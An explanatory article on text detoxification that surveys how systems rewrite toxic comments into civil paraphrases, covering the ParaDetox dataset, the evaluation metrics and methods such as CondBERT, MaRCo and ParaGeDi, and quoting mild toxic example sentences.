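# Text detoxification: rewriting toxic text into non-toxic paraphrases

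## What does it mean to detoxify a text?

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of a toxic message into a non-toxic one that keeps its meaning. For example, one program rewrote the comment "your types of examples are idiotic" as "Your types of examples are not good." The new sentence still rejects the examples, but without the insult. This example comes from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), which compared several programs' rewrites of the same toxic sentences. A good rewrite must be non-toxic, keep the original meaning, and be fluent, meaning that it reads like something a person would write.

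Each of these requirements is easy to meet if the others are ignored. A program that deletes offensive words returned "your types of examples are", which is inoffensive but not a complete sentence. A program that copies its input preserves the meaning and grammar perfectly, but it also preserves the insult. CondBERT, which replaces offensive words with inoffensive ones that are likely in context, produced "your types of examples are very interesting". This is polite and fluent, but close to the opposite of what the commenter meant.

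The same conflict appears during training. In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi (2018) removed the two parts of their system that kept it close to the wording of the input. The share of rewritten tweets that passed as inoffensive rose from 99.63% to 100%. But perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, rose from about 163 to 752, so the tweets were far less natural. They also strayed further from the originals.

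Wang (2026) points out in *AMEND* that adding up the three qualities lets a system earn a good total by changing the subject. With the weights Wang uses to rank candidate rewrites (0.55 for freedom from toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency), a harmless, well-formed sentence about something else would score 0.70 out of 1. Wang therefore discards every candidate that falls below a minimum for meaning or fluency before ranking the rest.

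### What counts as toxic

A text is toxic if people or a classifier judge it to be rude, insulting, obscene or hateful. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) calls toxicity an "umbrella term" for almost any undesirable behaviour online. The term covers at least three different things.

One kind of toxic text is profanity without hostility. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) count "I f—ing love this movie!!" as toxic in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, although they note that it carries no hateful intent. Removing one word leaves the message intact. Insults are harder to detoxify. In the ParaDetox collection, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?", which loses some of the speaker's contempt, arguably part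 of the message. Another kind is the hateful claim, such as the assertion that feminists cannot be good mothers or wives. It contains no swear word, and none of the crowd workers who tried to rewrite it for Logacheva and colleagues succeeded.

Research groups define toxicity differently. For a 2024 shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same data, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues chose texts with vulgar or profane wording, whether the underlying message was neutral or toxic, but excluded hateful messages that directly insult a person or group (*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*). *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for everything from rudeness to hate speech, meaning aggressive or offensive language against people who share a characteristic such as religion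 or race. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) also includes sarcasm, condescension and microaggressions (small slights, often unintended, against members of a group). Hate speech also has its own paired dataset, the 8,276 sentence pairs of *LLM in the Loop* (2025).

Two systems that both "remove toxicity" may be doing different jobs. The source of the text also matters, because a program that does well on tweets may have learned little more than a list of swear words. Logacheva and colleagues found that deleting or replacing common swear words made up more than a fifth of crowd workers' edits to Reddit and Twitter sentences, but only about 3% of their edits to sentences from the comment collection of Jigsaw, a Google unit.

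### Toxicity as a style

Most researchers treat detoxification as a case of text style transfer: changing one attribute of a text, such as its formality, while keeping its content. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) lists offensiveness as one such attribute. Dale and colleagues give the formal version. Call the toxic input x and the output y. One function, σ, assigns a text its style label; a second, δ, measures how similar two texts are in meaning; a third, ψ, measures fluency. A detoxification system has to produce a y such that

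σ(y) = non-toxic, δ(x, y) ≥ t₁ and ψ(y) ≥ t₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are minimum levels that the developer sets. The definition asks for enough similarity, and stops short of asking for identity. Dale and colleagues say why: whoever removes the toxicity from a text inevitably changes part of its meaning.

This definition relies on the assumption that a message's content can be separated from its rudeness. Dale and colleagues base their own systems on a more specific assumption, that toxic style shows up in rude or obscene marker words that have neutral synonyms. If that is true, detoxification amounts to finding those words and replacing them. Style transfer in general allows larger changes to content. In one published example of "male to female" transfer, a beard that makes someone look like a Viking became hair that makes them look like a mermaid. Nobody would accept such a change to their own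 comment, and Dale and colleagues argue that detoxification needs stricter control of meaning than most other style transfer.

The assumption holds fairly well for "idiotic" but poorly for "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", which does little besides insult. Logacheva and colleagues gave their workers a button to reject such sentences and left the rejected sentences out of the collection. These texts are called non-detoxifiable because no rewrite can make them non-toxic without changing what they say. Melnyk and colleagues had already conceded that their method works only when particular words cause the offence.

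### The machinery

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled. Logacheva and colleagues trained theirs on about a million sentences and counted a sentence as toxic when the probability exceeded 0.8. Researchers use classifiers at nearly every stage of detoxification, to pick toxic sentences out of a large collection, guide a rewriting system as it learns, choose among candidate rewrites and grade the results. If a classifier has wrongly learned to treat something as toxic, the error can therefore affect several stages.

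To compare the meanings of sentences, researchers use a model that converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The model is trained to give paraphrases vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

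These tools produce the usual scores. Style transfer accuracy (STA) measures how non-toxic the outputs are, typically as the share that a classifier labels non-toxic. Content similarity (SIM) is usually the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite. Fluency (FL) measures how natural and grammatical the rewrite is, which Logacheva and colleagues score with another classifier. The joint score (J) multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the products over the test set, so a rewrite that scores zero on any one measure adds nothing to the average. These scores often disagree with the judgments of human readers.

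On the 671 test sentences of ParaDetox, the conflict between the demands looks like this:

| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate baseline (returns the input unchanged) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Delete baseline (removes listed swear words) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DRG-Retrieve (returns a similar non-toxic sentence from a collection) | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
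| BART, fine-tuned on toxic and neutral pairs | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Each of the first three systems does very well on at least one score and fails on another. The retrieval system, for example, returns sentences that people wrote, which are fluent and non-toxic but don't preserve the meaning of the input.

BART, in the last row, is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns the whole input into vectors, and the decoder generates the output piece by piece, using those vectors and what it has generated so far. Translation systems work this way, and detoxifying text with such a model is much like translating rude English into civil English. BART was first trained on a general task, restoring damaged text. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples of the task at hand. Before fine-tuning, BART mostly copied its input and had a joint score of 0.01. Fine-tuning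 on 1,000 pairs raised the score to 0.62, and using about 12,000 pairs raised it to 0.68.

Prompting requires no extra training. The user describes the task to a large language model, a general-purpose text generator, which then rewrites the text. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) prints a complete prompt for Tatar, a Turkic language with few paired examples. The prompt assigns the model the role of a professional linguist and editor. It tells the model to remove insults, profanity and hate speech, leave everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes, and return only the sentence. It also tells the model not to block the content, as a precaution against refusal, in which a model declines to process toxic text. The prompt is few-shot because it includes a few worked examples; a prompt with none is zero-shot. One example turns an insult, roughly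 "what a fool you are", into "you are wrong". This rewrite is civil but makes a new claim, even though the example is supposed to teach the model how to preserve meaning.

### Rewriting and its alternatives

Social platforms usually block abusive messages, as Dementieva and colleagues observe in their 2024 overview. Blocking removes everything else in the message along with the abuse. Melnyk and colleagues offered rewriting as an alternative for both readers and writers. A reader might prefer a civil version to no message at all, and a writer who learns that a post is about to be blocked might accept a polite version.

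Masking toxic words with asterisks or a placeholder preserves the rest of the message, but readers can usually guess the hidden word, and the sentence is still hostile. (Some rewriting systems also mask words internally before replacing them with something milder.) Deleting the words is close to masking them. The instructions for the 2025 shared task permitted deletion only as a last resort, when annotators could find no neutral wording (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*).

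Rewriting toxic text is most easily confused with steering a language model so that it never produces toxic text, which researchers also call detoxification. The survey by Dan and colleagues includes four kinds of steering: filtering training data, further training on human preferences, adjusting word probabilities during generation and editing a model's internal representations. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* that a steered model may continue a prompt with anything non-toxic, whereas a rewriting system must stay faithful to an existing text. The techniques can be combined, as in ParaGeDi, a rewriting system that Dale and colleagues built by attaching a method for steering generation to a paraphrasing model.

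Detoxification has two main uses, both named in *RUSSE-2022* (2022), the report on a Russian competition: suggesting calmer versions of posts on social networks and moderating the output of chatbots. Dale and colleagues hold that nobody should alter a person's message without consent, so software should only suggest changes to posts. They see no such obstacle to cleaning up a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite toxic text that a model has generated, while *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites the toxic text in a model's training data.

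### A short history

Melnyk and colleagues built the first neural system for the task in 2018. They had no paired examples, so they trained an encoder-decoder model on unpaired offensive and inoffensive posts from Twitter and Reddit, using a classifier to check whether its output had switched from one category to the other. In 2020 *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, by Tran, Zhang and Soleymani, presented a pipeline that retrieves material, generates candidates and edits them into fluent sentences, again without pairs. A year later Dale and colleagues applied large pre-trained models to the task. In 2022 Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write neutral versions of some 12,000 toxic English sentences. Models fine-tuned on the resulting parallel corpus, ParaDetox, which pairs each toxic sentence with a non-toxic one of the same meaning, clearly beat the earlier systems in human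 evaluation. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the collection method to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, and the shared tasks covered nine languages in 2024 and fifteen in 2025. *GPT-DETOX* (2024), by Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few examples and outperformed the best fine-tuned systems on ParaDetox. For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), language models wrote the training pairs. Wang's system of October 2026 involves no fine-tuning for the task. It runs one small language model on an Apple computer and prompts it in turn as three kinds of editor and three kinds of critic.

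## How can a system learn to rewrite without paired examples?

Until 2022, researchers had millions of comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, but almost no pairs of a toxic comment and its non-toxic rewrite. Melnyk and colleagues trained their 2018 system on 58,642 offensive tweets and 1,962,224 inoffensive ones, none of them paired. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, since few people post an insult and then post the same thought politely. They are also slow to produce. For *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021), Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences, and only 427 of the 2,500 answers were usable. Some of the sentences contained only insults or threats, and the workers' answers were difficult to check.

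To train an encoder-decoder model on pairs, the developer gives it a toxic sentence and adjusts its parameters to make each word of the polite version more probable. The shortage of pairs matters because this method has no target output without the polite version.

Developers found two ways to work without paired examples. Some systems find the toxic words and replace only those, since most of the sentence is already acceptable. Others rewrite the whole sentence and use indirect tests in place of a reference rewrite, such as whether a classifier accepts the output. Most of these systems date from 2018 to 2024, and research has since moved towards large language models, but their errors are still instructive because they can often be traced to a particular step.

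### Editing in place

The method comes from work on turning positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), Li, Jia and colleagues noticed that a few words usually carry the sentiment. In "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" has to change, and the other words suggest what could replace it, since chicken can be described as "bland" but not as "rude".

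To find these words, Li and colleagues counted. For a phrase u of up to four words and a style v, the score is

s(u, v) = (count of u in texts of style v + λ) / (count of u in all other texts + λ).

Any phrase that scores above a threshold is a marker of the style. They set λ to 1, so a phrase that appears once in the negative reviews and never in the positive ones scores 2. Without λ, its score would be infinite. A phrase that appears 40 times on one side and once on the other scores 41/2 = 20.5, above the threshold of 15 that they used for Yelp reviews. Since the formula compares raw counts, it works best on collections of similar size. In the Twitter data described above, a word used at the same rate in offensive and inoffensive tweets would score about 0.03 instead of 1.

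The program deletes the markers from the original sentence and retrieves a sentence of the opposite style that is similar apart from its own markers. The simplest version returns the retrieved sentence unchanged. Another version moves the retrieved sentence's markers into the gaps in the original. In the strongest version, a neural network composes a new sentence from the original's remaining words and the retrieved markers.

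A version without retrieval shows most clearly how the network can learn without pairs. During training, its input is a review with the markers removed, c(x), together with the review's own label v. Its target is the original review x, so training maximises

Σ log p(x | c(x), v).

The user converts a review by supplying the opposite label. Many later systems also damage sentences and train a model to restore them.

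The method assumes that a few words carry a sentence's style. Li and colleagues checked this using Yelp sentences whose sentiment crowd workers had reversed. The workers kept 61% of the words that the program classed as content and changed 72% of those it classed as markers, so the assumption is roughly right for reviews. Toxicity is harder to handle this way because neutral comments, unlike positive reviews, contain no words that mark their style. The program can identify what to take out but has much less guidance about what to put in.

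Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mask and Infill*, dropped retrieval and filled the gaps with BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. They also refined the list of markers by multiplying each phrase's score by a classifier's probability that the phrase was positive, because counting alone had given "he did a" a score of 26 as a sign of a positive review. If the list matched nothing in a sentence, or left fewer than five words, they masked the words the classifier gave above-average weight.

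BERT by itself fills a gap with whatever is likely there, in any style. Wu and colleagues therefore gave it the desired style as an extra input and fine-tuned it to minimise

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | S̄, a) − η log p(â | Ŝ).

Here S̄ is the sentence with its markers masked, a is its original style and the tᵢ are the masked words. The first term falls as BERT gets better at restoring those words. Ŝ is the same sentence refilled in the opposite style, â, and the second term falls as a classifier assigns a higher probability that Ŝ has that style. η balances the two terms. Adding the classifier term raised the share of converted Yelp reviews with the requested sentiment from 43.5% to 97.3%.

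#### CondBERT

CondBERT applies this approach to toxicity. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, built a Russian version, and Dale and colleagues built an English one in the same year. It finds toxic words with logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a sentence. After training on labelled sentences, the weight of a word serves as its toxicity score. The English version masks every word whose score is above

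t = max(0.2, ½ · max(s₁, …, sₙ)),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the words in the sentence. The threshold rises with the most toxic word. If one word scores 1.0 and another 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 and the milder word stays.

BERT then suggests replacements, and CondBERT reranks them by lowering the probability of candidates with high toxicity scores and favouring those whose vectors are close to the original word's. CondBERT can also fill one gap with several words. It scores each sequence by the harmonic mean of the words' probabilities, n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ), which is low if any word is improbable.

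CondBERT gives a word the same score wherever it appears, so it can't detect an insult built from ordinary words. It can also miss slurs. In an example from Hallinan and colleagues, someone refuses to eat food touched by a person described with an ableist slur. CondBERT left the slur in place, while ParaGeDi, which regenerates the whole sentence, replaced it with "monk".

#### MaRCo

In the same example MaRCo, the system of Hallinan and colleagues, replaced the slur with "human being". Instead of scoring words, MaRCo looks for places where two language models disagree. Both start as copies of BART. The "expert" gets further training on a million non-toxic comments, and the "anti-expert" on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. The program hides one word of the input at a time and has both models predict it. This gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from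 the anti-expert. The distance between them at position i is

dᵢ = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺), with KL(A‖B) = Σ A(w) log(A(w)/B(w)),

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. (The paper calls dᵢ the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that measure compares each distribution with the average of the two.) MaRCo divides each distance by the average for the sentence and masks the positions that exceed a threshold.

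Since the program hides the word before it calculates the distance, the word itself has no effect on the result. MaRCo therefore masks places where an insult would fit, whether or not there is one. The refilling step has to sort out which of the masked words were harmless. It chooses each next word from the distribution

P = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻).

The z's are the raw scores that the original BART, the expert and the anti-expert give to each candidate word, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. α₁ and α₂ set the influence of the expert and anti-expert. The original BART receives the unmasked sentence and tends to copy it, while the other two receive the masked version.

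Suppose both α's are 1 and the original word is "moron". BART gives "moron" a score of 6 and "person" a score of 3. The expert gives them 1 and 4, and the anti-expert gives them 5 and 3. The total for "moron" is 6 + 1 − 5 = 2, and the total for "person" is 3 + 4 − 3 = 4, so "person" is the likelier choice. If the expert and anti-expert had given similar scores, they would have cancelled out, and "moron" would have been the likelier choice.

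#### Counterfactual generation

Bhan and colleagues started from the toxicity classifier itself. In research on explaining classifiers, a counterfactual is a slightly altered input that receives a different verdict. Given a classifier f and an input x, the task is to find

x_cf = the z that minimises c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x),

where c is a cost that includes the distance between the two texts. If the verdict on x is "toxic", a counterfactual of x is a detoxified sentence, at least according to the classifier.

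The system first estimates how much each word contributes to the verdict. One way is to remove words in many combinations and record how the classifier's output changes. It then masks the words that contribute most, fills the gaps with a BERT-type model and searches for the version with the lowest cost,

c = −p(non-toxic | z) + 0.3 · ½(1 − s(x, z)),

where s is the cosine similarity of the two sentences. In one example, the search changed a swear word to "hell" and also changed "you" to "they", which was unnecessary. To reduce such changes, the program measures how much each substitution contributed to the new verdict, and runs the search again with that information.

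This formula gives little weight to meaning. A similarity of zero adds only 0.15 to the formula's value, while going from certainly toxic to certainly non-toxic subtracts 1. The edits probably stay small mainly because the search begins with the original and replaces a few words at a time. In tests, the system stayed closer to the originals than CondBERT, MaRCo and ParaGeDi, although CondBERT removed more toxicity.

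Relying so heavily on one classifier is risky because the smallest change that switches its label to non-toxic may exploit a flaw in the classifier and leave the insult intact. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable classifier could pass text that is still toxic. They also warn that someone could use such a tool to get abuse past a filter.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Replacing words one by one can't fix a sentence that needs a different structure. A system that generates the sentence from scratch can restructure it, but it needs a constraint to keep the output close to the original meaning.

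Melnyk and colleagues trained an encoder E, a decoder G and a classifier C together. Call the original sentence x and its style sᵢ. The system rewrites it in the other style, sⱼ, to give x̂, and then rewrites x̂ back into the original style to give x̃. Training minimises the sum of five losses:

- −log p_G(x | E(x, sᵢ), sᵢ), which is low if the decoder can reproduce the sentence in its own style
- −log p_C(sⱼ | x̂), which is low if the classifier assigns the rewrite to the new style
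- −log p_G(x | E(x̂, sⱼ), sᵢ), the cycle-consistency loss, which is low if the decoder can recover the original from the rewrite
- −log p_C(sᵢ | x̃), which is low if the sentence that has been there and back has its old style again
- −log p_C(sᵢ | x), which trains the classifier on the real labelled sentences.

The second loss penalizes a system that copies its input, and the third penalizes one that answers every insult with the same polite phrase, because nobody could reconstruct the insult from that phrase.

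However, the system replaced a common swear word with "big" almost everywhere, producing sentences like "what big century are you living in?" and "life is so big cheap to some people". It probably did this because the substitution satisfies both losses. "Big" is inoffensive, so the classifier accepts it. If "big" regularly replaces the swear word, the decoder can learn to change it back, which keeps the cycle-consistency loss low. That loss measures whether the system can recover the original sentence, which is possible even when the rewrite doesn't preserve its meaning.

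Laugier and colleagues did without a classifier during training. They began with T5, a large pre-trained encoder-decoder, and fine-tuned it on about 90,000 toxic and 5.7 million civil sentences from news-site comments. The model, CAE-T5, receives a sentence with about 15% of its words masked or altered, written η(x), and a short code for the sentence's style, α(x). It learns to restore the sentence by minimising

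L_DAE = −log p(x | η(x), α(x)).

During training, the model fills gaps in toxic sentences with the toxic code and in civil sentences with the civil code, so it learns to choose words that match the code. To detoxify a sentence, the model receives it with the civil code. A cycle-consistency loss like the one above encourages the model to keep the content.

The model hardly changed its input when it used T5's usual connections between encoder and decoder. Laugier and colleagues removed the connections that give the decoder access to every word of the input, and gave it a single vector for the whole sentence instead. This made rewriting possible, but one vector has to hold all of the comment's content. Of the 100 outputs they examined, 34% contained invented material, often in just part of the sentence, and the problem was worse for longer comments. A claim that half of teachers "don't have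 any f\*cks to give" became a claim that half of them don't have a PhD. In 17% of outputs, including some of those with invented material, the text continued past the point where it should have stopped.

CAE-T5 also tended to reverse the writer's opinion. It turned "the most idiotic post i have ever read" into "the most important thing i have read". Laugier and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which toxic comments are usually negative as well as rude. A model that learns the difference between toxic and civil comments from unpaired examples therefore also learns to turn criticism into praise. A paired example that replaced "idiotic" with "wrong" would show the model how to remove the rudeness and keep the criticism.

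#### ParaGeDi

Dale and colleagues avoided training a rewriting model from unpaired text. ParaGeDi uses a paraphraser, a T5 model that already knows how to restate a sentence, and adjusts its choice of words as it writes. (The paraphraser did learn from pairs, but these were ordinary paraphrases, which are much easier to find than toxic and neutral versions of a sentence.) For an input x and a desired style c, the probability of the next word yₜ is

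P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, c) ∝ P_para(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) · P_D(c | y₁…yₜ)^w.

P_para is the paraphraser's own probability for the word. P_D is the probability that the new text, including the candidate word, has the desired style. It comes from a smaller language model trained on toxic and non-toxic text with style labels. By Bayes' rule,

P_D(c | y₁…yₜ) = P(c) · P(y₁…yₜ | c) / Σ P(c′) · P(y₁…yₜ | c′),

where the sum covers both styles. In other words, the program compares how probable the text would be as non-toxic writing and as toxic writing. An exponent w greater than 1 strengthens the effect. Dale and colleagues also add a small constant to the style model's probabilities, so that words rare in both styles don't receive extreme corrections, and they set upper and lower limits on the correction.

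### Two sentences, four systems

Logacheva and colleagues print the outputs of several systems for the same toxic sentences. Two of them show well how the methods differ:

| System | "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit" | "at least one party gives a crap about humans after birth" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete baseline | … still | … gives a about humans after birth |
| CondBERT | … still exist today | … gives a whole story about humans after birth |
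| ParaGeDi | … still intact | … doesn't believe in human life after birth |
| BART, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | … are still bad | … cares about humans after birth |

In the sentence about Venezuela, the swear word is the only word that expresses a judgment. The delete baseline removes it because it is on the baseline's word list, and the sentence loses its point.

CondBERT has to replace the swear word with something. "Economies of Venezuela, Iraq, etc still" can continue in many ways, including "exist today", and the surrounding words give little hint that the writer was complaining. Comparing candidates with the original word's vector should have favoured something like "bad", but this may not help much when the swear word has many senses. The toxicity penalty may also have discouraged harsh but printable words such as "terrible", because they are common in toxic comments. CondBERT compares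 single words, and no later step checks the finished sentence against the original.

ParaGeDi's paraphraser has access to the whole original while it writes, so its mistake needs a different explanation. Some invented numbers show how the formula could produce it. Suppose that after "still" the paraphraser gives the swear word a probability of 0.6, "bad" 0.2 and "intact" 0.02, and the style model puts the chance that the resulting text is non-toxic at 0.01, 0.3 and 0.95. If w is 1, the products are 0.006, 0.06 and 0.019, so "bad" scores highest. If w is 3, "bad" falls to about 0.005 and "intact" only to 0.017, so "intact" scores highest. The style term depends only on the new text, so it gives "bad" no credit for matching the original meaning. A large enough w can therefore outweigh the higher probability that the paraphraser gives to a word that preserves the meaning.

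The same bias could explain a worse error in the same collection, where ParaGeDi rewrote an obscenity followed by "i wont do what you tell me" as "I'll do what you say."

The sentence about "humans after birth" contains the idiom "gives a crap", which a good rewrite replaces as a unit with "cares". CondBERT masked only "crap", so the replacement had to be another object of "gives", and the result was "whole story". ParaGeDi could restructure the sentence, but its paraphrase nearly reversed the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues see this as a general risk of generating sentences from scratch.

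BART was trained on thousands of toxic sentences paired with rewrites by crowd workers. From these pairs it could learn directly that a vulgar judgment becomes a mild one in the same direction, whereas unpaired sentences show this only indirectly, if at all.

### Unsupervised rewriting since 2024

By 2025, CondBERT and ParaGeDi had become baselines for newer systems. *LLM in the Loop* compares both with a BART model trained on hate speech paired with rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model. When a language model can write the pairs, developers have less reason to invent training methods that don't need them.

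Work that avoids training on pairs now mostly relies on prompting. Pesaranghader and colleagues chose prompting in 2024 because earlier methods, with or without pairs, needed fine-tuning and the computing power to do it. Dementieva and colleagues had already tried prompting in their 2021 Russian study. They gave toxic sentences to ruGPT3, a Russian language model with at most 760 million parameters, along with the instruction "Paraphrase". They also tried few-shot prompts, which do use a few pairs.

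Prompting replaces the special losses with an instruction in ordinary language, and the model uses what it learned about paraphrase and politeness in its general training. Prompted systems still use parts of the older ones. The 2026 system by El Attar and colleagues adds lists of toxic words to the prompt, much as the earlier editors used lists of markers. Wang's 2026 system checks the finished sentence against its minimums for meaning and fluency. CondBERT had no such check, and a good one would have caught the error "still exist today".

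## How are pairs of toxic and neutral sentences made, and what do they add?

The BART model in the comparison above learned from pairs that crowd workers wrote for less than half a cent each. Logacheva and colleagues hired the workers through Yandex.Toloka, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For an earlier corpus of informal sentences and their formal versions, crowd workers did the writing and experts reviewed it. Logacheva and colleagues had crowd workers do the reviewing too, which saved time and money.

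### The ParaDetox pipeline

They began with 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources: Jigsaw's comment collection, Reddit and Twitter. To make the work easier, they chose sentences of 5 to 20 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Each sentence then went through up to three tasks:

1. Three workers each rewrite the sentence so that it is no longer offensive but means the same, or click "I can't rewrite the text".
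2. Other workers compare each rewrite with the original and judge whether the two mean the same.
3. Workers look at the rewrites that passed and judge whether they contain insults or swear words.

Three to five people answered each checking question. To combine their answers, Logacheva and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the correct answers and the workers' reliability together. It gives more weight to workers who often agree with the others, recalculates the answers with the new weights, and repeats. The researchers kept only answers with an estimated confidence above 90%.

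Workers earned $0.02 per page of five rewriting tasks, but only for rewrites that passed both checks. They earned money for clicking "I can't rewrite the text" only if another worker had also clicked it for that sentence. Without this condition, clicking the button would have been the easiest way to get paid. Workers also risked a ban if they copied the input, wrote fewer than three words, more than doubled the length or finished implausibly fast.

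No task checked fluency. Logacheva and colleagues expected the meaning check to catch nonsense, and it probably did, but smaller errors got through, such as "now i feel like worthless".

The workers produced 20,437 acceptable rewrites of 12,610 sentences. The total cost was $811.55, or about $0.07 for each sentence with at least one acceptable rewrite. The three sources gave quite different results:

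| Source | Sentences tried | Sentences rewritten | Share of edits that only deleted or replaced a common swear word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 7,000 | 3,054 | 3% |
| Reddit | 7,000 | 4,947 | 28% |
| Twitter | 7,000 | 4,609 | 22% |

Workers made an average of 1.36 edits per sentence, counting each deletion, insertion or replacement of a word or group of adjacent words as one edit. The average sentence length fell from 12.1 words to 10.4. Nobody told the workers to keep their edits small, but the payment rules may have encouraged it, because small edits are quick and likely to pass the meaning check. Some workers did more than necessary, tidying up slang and spelling or replacing neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms.

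The list of swear words was short, so changing "moron" to "person" counted as an ordinary edit. The low figure for Jigsaw therefore doesn't mean that workers restructured most of its sentences.

The meaning check was fairly lenient. "Delete the page and shut up" has three accepted rewrites: "Delete the page and stay silent", "please delete the page" and "delete the page". Only the first keeps both demands. A model trained on all three learns to sometimes drop a hostile clause altogether.

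### Searching existing paraphrases

Logacheva and colleagues also looked for existing pairs in ParaNMT, a collection of about 50 million pairs of English paraphrases produced by machine translation. They used a toxicity classifier to find pairs with one toxic and one neutral sentence. They kept those with a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.8, because less similar sentences were often not true paraphrases, and in very similar pairs the sentences were usually either both toxic or both neutral.

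This left 500,000 pairs, 1% of the collection. Crowd workers checked a random sample of 6,000 for meaning and toxicity and approved 1,393, or 23%. In ParaDetox, workers had managed to rewrite 60% of the sentences. Checking a pair costs less than writing one, but so many pairs failed that each good one cost $0.08, about the same as in ParaDetox. At these rates, checking all 500,000 would have cost about $8,700 and yielded about 116,000 good pairs.

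### What training on pairs adds

Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned BART on several versions of the data and tested each model on the same 671 ParaDetox sentences:

| Training data | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ParaDetox, all rewrites of 11,939 sentences | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ParaDetox, one rewrite per sentence | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
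| ParaDetox, 1,000 pairs | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| ParaNMT, 1,393 pairs approved by workers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| ParaNMT, 500,000 unchecked pairs | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The 1,393 checked pairs were more useful than 500,000 unchecked ones. The model trained on the unchecked pairs left much more toxicity in place. If the sample is representative, about three quarters of those pairs would have failed the workers' checks. The comparison between ParaDetox and ParaNMT is less fair, because the test sentences come from ParaDetox, which gives an advantage to models that have learned its style of editing.

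Logacheva and colleagues concluded from the score of 0.62 that 1,000 pairs are enough for good detoxification, although they warned that automatic scores can mislead. CondBERT and ParaGeDi, which learned without pairs, also scored 0.62. When six language-technology researchers judged several systems' rewrites of 200 sentences, they found 15% of CondBERT's and 37% of ParaGeDi's acceptable in all three respects, compared with 76% for BART trained on the full data. They didn't judge the model trained on 1,000 pairs, so the quality of its rewrites remains uncertain despite its score.

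The same judgments suggest that pairs mainly help a model preserve meaning. The researchers found that the fully trained BART preserved the meaning in 92.5% of its rewrites, compared with 41.5% for ParaGeDi and 25% for CondBERT. BART removed toxicity less often, in 83% of cases, compared with about 93% for each of the other two.

Adding more pairs eventually stops helping, at least when a model is trained on pairs in one language and tested in another. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova and colleagues took a multilingual model that could already detoxify text, fine-tuned it on increasing numbers of English or Russian pairs, and tested it on Tatar. Its scores levelled off or fell after about 7,000 English pairs or 5,000 Russian ones.

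### Experts and context

In *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) took the more expensive approach of paying three sociolinguists $30 an hour to rewrite Reddit comments. They collected 5,800 comments that a classifier had flagged as offensive and moderators had removed. The sociolinguists discarded comments that were inoffensive or that they couldn't rewrite without changing the intent, which left about 2,000 pairs.

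The experts first tried a local change, such as replacing "you're an idiot" with "you're not competent". If that wasn't enough, they paraphrased more freely. A call for protesters to drag a politician out of his home and hold a public trial became "Protesters should go for a public trial." The classifier labeled only 68% of the experts' rewrites as inoffensive, but it also labeled "a rape victim should not be the one to blame" as offensive, so the true share is probably higher.

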